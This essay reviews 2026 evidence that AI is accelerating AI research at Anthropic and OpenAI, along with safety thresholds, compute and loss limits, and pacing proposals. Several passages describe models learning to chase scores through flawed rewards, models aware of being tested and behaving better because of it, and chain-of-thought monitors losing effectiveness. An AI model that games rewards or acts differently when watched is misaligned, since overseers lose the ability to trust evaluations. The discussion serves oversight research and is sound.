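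Task length also explains only part of what makes work hard for AI, so a single time horizon for "research" averages over tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

### Replies to Naam

One of the three objections Naam lists to the comparison is that the ECI may not be the right measure. Naam didn't have a METR measurement for every model, and an error in converting ECI scores into hours would carry into the ratios. But the known errors look too small to explain the whole gap. The 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered would still leave a 14-fold gap for OpenAI. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would widen the gap.

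Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best AI can do. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Naam complains that Anthropic has published much less detail than OpenAI, which makes the objection hard to check. Such a lead could affect the 133-fold figure, which uses the most capable models. It wouldn't explain the 33-fold figure, because Naam got that by comparing OpenAI's results with the extrapolation for matching models.

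The third objection, that some of the tasks were impossible, could matter more. Researchers often try things that turn out not to work, and an agent can fail because the idea was bad or the data didn't exist. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length, even if it never makes a mistake. Benchmarks contain far fewer impossible tasks, since people have completed most benchmark tasks. A 50% horizon would be a fairer comparison because it is less sensitive to impossible tasks.

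Independent evidence supports Naam's broader point that benchmarks favour work with clear answers. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics, and such tasks are also easy to put in a benchmark. Newsroom America reports that, for its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

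Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. But four months is a short period, and staff may have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI could give some of the same tasks to its own researchers each month. Their failure rate would show how many of the tasks were impossible, and the time they took would show whether the work was getting harder.

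## Have AI trends broken since 2024, and is AI-run research the cause?

Benchmarks may overstate what AI can do inside a company, but forecasters also care about how quickly the measurements are changing. Three series have become steeper since 2024:

| Series | Date of the bend | New slope compared with the old one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best ECI score from any developer | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
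| Anthropic's models, on the company's own version of the ECI | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| Pretraining loss of OpenAI's models | February 2026 | 7.1 times |

The cause of each bend matters for forecasts. If AI now does enough research to speed up its own development, progress should keep accelerating, and even a line fitted to the latest data will underestimate it. If instead companies found a better way to train models, or fixed something that had been holding them back, progress may continue at the new pace or slow down again.

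The ECI bend is based on the longest record. Epoch AI finds a similar bend in METR's time horizons, though smaller (40%) and six months later. Around that time, AI companies let models use more computing power to answer questions, relied more on reinforcement learning, and released the first reasoning models.

The acceleration doesn't appear in every measure. When Epoch AI built an index from a version of the coding benchmark WeirdML, a single straight line fitted the scores best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Companies haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions, which may be why progress on it didn't speed up.

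### Finding a bend with 13 models

To look for a bend, a forecaster can fit two line segments that meet:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is time and τ is the date of the bend. The last term is zero before τ, so the slope is b until then and b + c afterwards. A computer can try many dates, find the best a, b and c for each, and keep the date that gives the smallest total squared error.

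Two line segments always fit the data at least as well as a single straight line, because they have two more adjustable numbers. Statisticians therefore require a minimum improvement before accepting a bend. Under one common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, a bend in a series of 13 AI models has to cut the squared error by about a third. Random scatter will sometimes produce an improvement that large, because the method picks whichever date fits best.

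Cotra, Denain and Cunningham had data on 13 OpenAI models, and the ones that determine the later slope came out within about nine months of each other. The later slope is 0.156 a year, compared with 0.022 earlier. An error of 0.03 in the loss gap between the first and last of these later models would change the later slope by 0.04, nearly twice the earlier slope. Removing the bend completely would take an error of about 0.1, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Loss is therefore probably falling faster than before, but the estimate that it is falling seven times as fast is unreliable.

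The earlier slope also averages over uneven progress. Loss fell from 0.99 to 0.91 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in about a year at most, then barely changed for almost three years. The recent pace is seven times the average over that whole period, but at most about twice the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI had so little held-out text. The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have exaggerated the bend but can't explain it, because the bend came two years later. If the new tokenizer splits text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, which would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was.

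### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models without charge but didn't pay it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

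Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers can't see key intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

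Bot Mutiny mentions two other complications. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's version of the ECI gives a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

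When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies. METR also warns that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make its recent pace look more impressive than it is.

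### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the first gains in late 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

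AI could be causing most of the acceleration without running the research. METR found that models could not yet make major contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that the models soon might. For now, AI's effect would come mainly from making human researchers faster.

How much AI has sped up progress depends on the total speedup as well as AI's 80% share of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the figure for all developers, 1.4, is the better guide, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.4 and alone would make progress about 1.3 times as fast.

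Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would need to be for AI to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

1. Capabilities improve because companies use more computing power and because they find better algorithms. AI speeds up only the algorithms, so these must improve more than twice as fast. If they supplied half of the earlier growth, they must improve three times as fast, because half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
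2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. If both matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the speed-up of researchers must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up of researchers has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that it is now about ten.

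This means each researcher would get ten days of work done in a day. Anthropic employees have estimated as much as 12 days in informal polls, but METR gave the polls little weight because people answered without much thought. The second step also depends heavily on the assumed split between researchers' and experiments' contributions. If researchers contributed 70% and experiments 30%, the range would be 2.7 to 4.8 instead of 4 to 9.

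In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, calculated that this implies researchers are more than twice as productive if each line is as useful as it used to be, but others at METR disagree.

Cotra's calculation can also be an argument against METR's attribution. If a tenfold speed-up of researchers is hard to believe, AI may account for less than 80% of the acceleration, or progress may not have doubled.

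### A jump or a steeper slope?

Anthropic's data may show a single jump rather than a bend in the trend. In 2026 the company introduced Mythos, a class of models larger than its earlier Opus models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could fit one jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace. The unreleased models in METR's data don't fit that pattern, and adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

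A one-off gain should change a forecast less than a lasting increase in the pace of progress. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and a larger model adds a one-off seven points. Scores rise by 22 points that year, which looks like nearly one and a half times the old pace, but the best forecast for the following year is still a 15-point rise.

The data may contain both a jump and a steeper slope after it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, made it 1.69 times the old one. dprkay suspects that the pace was about one and a half times the old one for much of 2026 and doubled only recently, but also thinks the error bars are wide enough that the whole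 pattern could be noise.

The Opus models on their own rose even faster, by almost 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. They can't keep this up for long without overtaking the larger models. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may be training the smaller models on what Mythos produces, which would let them catch up quickly and then slow down. Extending the Opus line would project a temporary gain far into the future.

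### One speed-up for each company

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers an explanation that doesn't require AI-run research. The 2024 bend in the best ECI scores came from OpenAI, which sped up, overtook its rivals and then set most of the records, while Anthropic's models continued at their old pace. Anthropic had a bend of about the same size in late 2025, which also shows up in the public ECI scores.

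OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their own pace once, so progress across the whole field is not four times as fast as before 2024. OpenAI's bend came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody attributed it to AI agents doing research, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's bend shouldn't have the same cause, arriving a year or so later.

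Several of METR's findings fit this account. METR thinks that other factors helped to start the acceleration, and a partial catch-up by Anthropic would also explain the lower figure for all developers. METR is confident that training compute didn't grow faster, but this account doesn't require it to, because Anthropic could have moved a larger share of the same computing power into reinforcement learning. One Anthropic researcher quoted by METR preferred an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

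However, METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still credited AI with most of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check that judgement, but METR was much better placed than nostalgebraist to notice if a change in training explained the whole acceleration.

Reinforcement learning also can't keep taking a larger share of computing power. If its share starts at 5% and doubles every six months, it reaches 80% after two years and can't double again. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. If Anthropic's faster pace continues after then, something else must be sustaining it.

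The two explanations are compatible. Reinforcement learning could have started Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and AI assistance could have become the main cause as the models improved. METR holds a similar view.

### Two years of delayed progress at OpenAI

Reinforcement learning can't explain the bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss, because pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that ordinary human research is enough to explain the bend. For two years, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026, just when the loss began to fall faster, it had a new model, nicknamed Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply two years of improvements and much more computing power at the same time.

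gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks it is the explanation that others have to beat, and criticises Cotra, Denain and Cunningham for leaving it out. The loss figures make it plausible. Loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 0.76 by the autumn of 2026, or 0.15 in three and a half years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.04 a year, which is faster than the old slope but only about a quarter of the recent one.

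If gw is right, the steep fall should end once OpenAI has used up its delayed improvements. Forecasts that extend the line to Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 would then be weaker, because the pace needed to reach that window within six months might not last.

### What each cause implies for the feedback loop

Even people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration may have to change what they expect later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable.

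If AI caused the acceleration, the first link is stronger than Davidson had thought. If it didn't, progress must have responded more strongly than expected to human research, so the third link is stronger. Davidson concludes that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must think at least one link is stronger.

However, a better training method can produce a large gain once without showing much about how hard the next one will be. The third link would then have been strong only for that one idea.

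Davidson also thinks a doubling driven by labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments makes extra labour almost useless. This argument holds only if METR is right about AI's share. Davidson acknowledges that the shortage could still become severe later, so an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

### How the forecasts moved

METR's assessment surprised many forecasters. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised, and points out that about six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

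Cotra extrapolated the acceleration itself. If faster research produces better AI, which makes research faster still, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A simplified version shows what this depends on. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace, so that a year's worth of old progress takes six months, and each such year's worth multiplies the pace by m. The periods get shorter and shorter, and they add up to:

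T = 0.5 / (1 − 1/m) years

| Pace multiplies by | Time until the formula goes to infinity |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 1.4 | 1 year 9 months |
| 1.2 | 3 years |

All three rows assume a positive feedback exponent, and none includes a limit on chips or experiments. There is little evidence about m. In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI's speed-up rose from 1.2 in May 2026 to 1.7 in November. That is a factor of 1.4 over roughly a year of progress at the old pace, but it rests on two uncertain estimates.

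Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts the most. Less than three months before METR's assessment, they had published forecasts from their model of AI research. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. After the assessment, every member of the group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

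They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model in which AI's speed-up is 1.7 | February 2027 |

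The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's estimate. The last method also treats the 1.7 as a fact. Suppose METR would report a speed-up of this size 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who initially thought there was a 4% chance that the speed-up was real should then raise that only to 25%. If false alarms happened just 2% of the time, they should raise it to a little over 60%.

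On the other hand, the original 4% came from a model that may have been badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues have looked for the flaw but haven't reached a firm conclusion. Their revision is reasonable if they now distrust the old model, but the new dates depend heavily on an assessment, and nobody outside METR and Anthropic can examine its best evidence.

Other forecasters still expect a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published three weeks after METR's assessment, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The medians make the disagreement look larger than it is over the next few years. Erdil's 20% is lower than the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65%, even though his estimate covers an extra year,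 but still high enough to matter to anyone planning for 2028.

### Measurements that could separate the explanations

OpenAI's future ECI scores are one way to test whether AI-run research is speeding up progress. OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning in 2024, so on nostalgebraist's account it has already had its speed-up. A second speed-up would need another cause, though this could be the recent fall in pretraining loss. To account for that fall, forecasters could apply Ivanov's method to OpenAI's models and measure how quickly capabilities improve at a given loss. Better reinforcement learning should speed up only these improvements, whereas AI that helps with all kinds of research should also speed up pretraining.

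Anthropic's scores will take longer to interpret. Suppose they are rising by 29 points a year, and AI's help makes the pace grow by another 40% over the next year. The scores would be about 1.5 points above a straight line after six months and about six points above it after a year. Epoch AI's interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, spans about seven points, from 151.5 to 158.4, so six months of new models probably wouldn't be enough to distinguish a steady pace from an accelerating one.

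Tests that companies don't train for could give an earlier answer. If WeirdML and similar benchmarks also start to improve faster, a general improvement in research becomes a more likely explanation. If progress speeds up only on tasks whose answers a computer can check, reinforcement learning remains the simpler explanation.

Anthropic already has some of the most useful data. The share of its computing power used for reinforcement learning each month would show whether the acceleration began when that share rose, and whether it continued after the share levelled off. Its estimates of algorithmic progress would show whether researchers are finding improvements faster. Anthropic could let a second outside group examine this evidence without making it public.

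A controlled experiment would measure AI's contribution most directly. A company could take pairs of similar research projects, randomly give one team in each pair the latest models and the other year-old models, and compare how much each team improves training. It would need to assign the projects instead of asking for volunteers, because METR's earlier study of coding uplift lost many of the people who expected AI to help them most. However, half the teams would work more slowly, which a company racing its competitors may be unwilling to accept.

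## Do thresholds help decision-makers act in time?

Anthropic had no experiment of this kind to rely on in 2026, but part of its safety policy already depended on whether thresholds help decision-makers act in time. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, and the version in force since July includes a threshold for AI-run research. Anthropic decided in November that it had met this threshold, so we can check how much warning the threshold gave.

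### The life of one threshold

As Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One depends on the model: it must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other depends on the whole system of people, chips and models that does the research. It requires "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

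- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would get in two years at the baseline pace. The baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research.
- AI's automation of research or engineering could plausibly explain a substantial part of the speed-up, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it will probably bring even greater acceleration.

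In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before, and that models had saturated its best task-based tests. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than twofold.

METR saw the private version of that report and, according to Zinner, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

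Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. The wording changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote or decided |
| --- | --- |
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had already missed one in this way before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
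| 10 November | The company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The next day, Cotra compared that estimate with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The last two entries in the table are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole.

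If the threshold was crossed by mid-July, Anthropic took almost four months to declare it. At twice the old pace, that is as much progress as used to take nearly eight months.

The declaration had few immediate consequences. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications. For this stage, it plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans to do security research and test its models' alignment more systematically. The policy also contains more demanding measures, but only as industry-wide recommendations, because Anthropic says it can't commit to them alone. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company has no plans to let Claude build its successors without substantial human oversight and is considering changing the policy to preserve human control.

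Anthropic took a more concrete step on 30 November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into security and alignment. If Anthropic's models gain about 29 points a year on its version of the ECI, six weeks corresponds to a little over three points. The threshold may not have caused the delay. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that on 12 September, two months before the company declared the crossing, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down.

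The threshold worked reasonably well as an early warning. Anthropic declared that it had been crossed while METR still thought the risk from the July models had been low. But a warning is useful only if someone has decided how to respond to it, and much of the response had not yet been decided.

### Why nobody could name the day

The threshold was 2, and the measurements were too imprecise to show whether Anthropic was above or below it. METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure was above 2 is about 37% taking 1.9 as the best guess, or 56% taking the middle of the interval. More careful analysis of the same scores would not have resolved this uncertainty.

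The baseline adds to the uncertainty, because someone has to decide how long a fast stretch must last before it counts as sustained. If Anthropic's models now gain 29 points a year and their fastest earlier sustained pace was 15, the ratio is 1.93. If an earlier stretch at 18 points a year counts as sustained, the ratio is 1.6.

Waiting for a full year of data would add further delay. Suppose the pace rises steadily from the baseline to three times the baseline over two years. It reaches twice the baseline after 12 months, but the average over the previous 12 months reaches that level only in month 18. By then the pace is 2.5 times the baseline. The scores also describe finished models, so the research behind them is even older. This is why the policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a score, especially because Anthropic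 removed its forecasts for future models from METR's published assessment.

Better tests would help, but Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

People also disagreed about the cause. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, although it thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. If reinforcement learning explains most of the speed-up, as nostalgebraist suggests, the pace of progress could have doubled without meeting the policy's second condition. The policy requires only a plausible link to AI, which is sensible, since proof might take another year. But the cause matters less to a government than to a forecaster of runaway growth, because officials have half as long to prepare for each new level of ability whether AI or a better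 training method doubled the pace.

Anthropic wrote the threshold, collected the data, decided what to publish and judged whether the threshold had been crossed. Its *Risk Report* (2026) also includes an update to the threshold. There were already reasons for concern about how the company judged its own evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the staff survey was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, and it asked for more leading indicators.

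A company that assesses itself can also have reasons to disclose that it has crossed a threshold. If it is selling shares, it may benefit from telling investors that its technology is improving itself, and it can face legal claims if it hides a serious risk. These incentives may help to explain why Anthropic announced the crossing in a share prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

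Anthropic could have reduced the delay by acting once there was a 10% chance that the acceleration had reached 2, rather than waiting until it probably had. With the same spread of errors, this would have meant acting at an estimate of about 1.6. Mowshowitz points out that the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models had already given a figure of about 1.7. This rule would also cause more false alarms, which is acceptable if the first response takes little effort.

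### Counting operations

Lawmakers have preferred to set thresholds by the number of operations used to train a model, which is easier to measure than its capabilities. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations to decide which models are subject to their safety rules. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, used 10^25. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the chips and electricity used, without anyone having to agree on what the model can do.

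The weakness became clear in December 2026, when Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to 机器之心, many used far fewer. Kaplan thinks algorithms have improved so quickly that a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10^26 operations.

This problem gets worse at a rate that can be estimated. If a model of a given capability needs C₀ operations today and algorithms become g times as efficient each year, then after t years it needs:

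C(t) = C₀ / g^t

Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3.5 and 10 for g across the whole process of developing a model. At those yearly rates, the operations needed would fall to a tenth in 22 or 12 months. Since June, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, which would therefore make up for only one or two years of progress.

Lawmakers could instead write a falling threshold into the law. If it fell 3.5-fold a year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would drop to about 7 × 10^23 after four years, roughly twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The law would then cover many small developers. Whether that is excessive depends on which danger the law is meant to address. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous no matter how many people can train one, but only the leading companies are likely to start an intelligence explosion.

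Limiting a company's computing power may work better than using computing power to classify models. Kaplan still regards it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments as well as training. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the total that a company spends on improving capabilities. Such a limit would restrict the search for better algorithms, which a limit on single training runs does not affect.

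It is hard to define which work counts as capabilities research. Companies would relabel work to avoid the limit, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. They also want companies to be able to use the rest of their chips for safety research and for serving customers, so they want a narrower definition than the simplest one, which would count everything an AI company does.

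### A common limit on loss

Pachocki wants limits tied more closely to what a model has learned. He proposes that AI companies agree on "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they have reached a specific safety milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning. He expects that as loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, these monitors and other current alignment checks will work less well and models will become more aware of being tested.

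This has an advantage over Anthropic's threshold because it specifies in advance what would have to be true before development could continue. Loss also doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and companies can measure it early. Cotra welcomed it as a natural basis for limits, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post the company's most important publication in a while.

The most obvious objection, and the easiest to fix, is that companies' models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Anthropic's published losses fall from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761. A limit of 0.70 that ignored this difference would leave OpenAI room for a better model but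 would have ruled out every Claude model since 2023.

Dividing the loss by the average number of characters per token corrects for this. If one model has a loss of 0.76 on tokens that average four characters, its loss per character is 0.19. Another model with a loss of 0.60 on tokens that average three characters looks better but is slightly worse, at 0.20 per character. The companies would also have to use the same test text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an independent organisation could fairly easily provide it.

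Gaming is harder to prevent. A company under a limit wants its loss to look worse than it is, and customers don't pay for low loss. 机器之心 lists several methods that Kaplan describes, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or training the model partly on a goal other than predicting the next token. None of these has to make the finished model less useful. Hiding capability on a broad index like the ECI is harder, because the company must either release a worse product or lie about its scores.

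Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. But they admit that what counts as cheating may be unclear. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, even though this changes the model's loss.

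The limit also would not cover training after pretraining. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5, at 0.876, and allowed the more capable o3, at 0.902. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could then design better models despite the limit.

Kaplan worries that companies would respond by putting smaller pretrained models through more intense reinforcement learning, which could make them less safe. Anthropic trains models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan supports the argument with results from four models that went through later training together. In automated tests of misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better, they scored:

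| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
| --- | --- |
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. The comparison also suggests only that better pretraining goes with better behaviour, not that extra reinforcement learning makes a given model behave worse, which is the other half of the argument. However, OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems monitoring them to improve as well.

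A limit on loss also lets companies keep finding better algorithms while it is in force, then use them all when it ends. If algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year and the limit lasted a year, the first training run afterwards would be as effective as one with 3.5 times the computing power, so steady progress would become a sudden jump. Thieves could also steal the unused methods, and a country outside the agreement could apply them at once.

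Despite this, Larsen and colleagues support the limit, with an independent judge. Almost every way of slowing AI down lets algorithms, chips or finished models accumulate. The delay still gives safety researchers time, and governments could lift the limit gradually. But they prefer measures that also slow the search for algorithms. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, says nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue, which would be a problem for any limit of this kind.

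### Several measures at once

Kaplan would instead use loss as an early warning and combine it with other measurements. These are, according to 机器之心, the finished model's score on a broad index such as the ECI, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how involved people remain in that research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing related figures, including how the company divides its computing power.

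Combining measures closes some gaps. A company that switched from pretraining to reinforcement learning would escape a limit on loss, but its ECI scores would still rise. Someone has to decide how many measures must agree, however. Suppose there are four, each with a 70% chance of detecting a real crossing and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule | Chance of detecting a real crossing | Chance of a false alarm |
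| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one measure is enough | 99% | 34% |
| All four must agree | 24% | 0.01% |

In practice, measures tend to be wrong at the same time, so the gap would be smaller. But a company that can choose the rule after seeing the results can nearly always justify carrying on. It has to fix the rule beforehand, and the rule should depend on what action the alarm triggers.

Kaplan's proposal also includes a mild response. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait a number of days before using it for capabilities research, and test it during that time. A false alarm would delay the research only by those days, so a rule that needs only one measure would make sense. A moratorium lasting years would need much stronger evidence.

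Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. Such access matters because companies' internal models are ahead of the ones they release. Anthropic's strongest released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's version of the ECI, but Anthropic had an internal model with a score of 181.8 in September and one with 186.3 in November. A threshold that applies only at release could therefore take effect months after a company has started using a model to do research.

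### Limiting the pace itself

A government could also limit how quickly capabilities grow without setting a maximum level. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, which would let the government require such limits. The Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others.

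Slowing AI progress suits people who think institutions need more time but can't say which ability will be dangerous. It delays new abilities but doesn't keep AI below any particular level. If the pace falls from 30 ECI points a year to 15, an ability that would have arrived in one year arrives in two.

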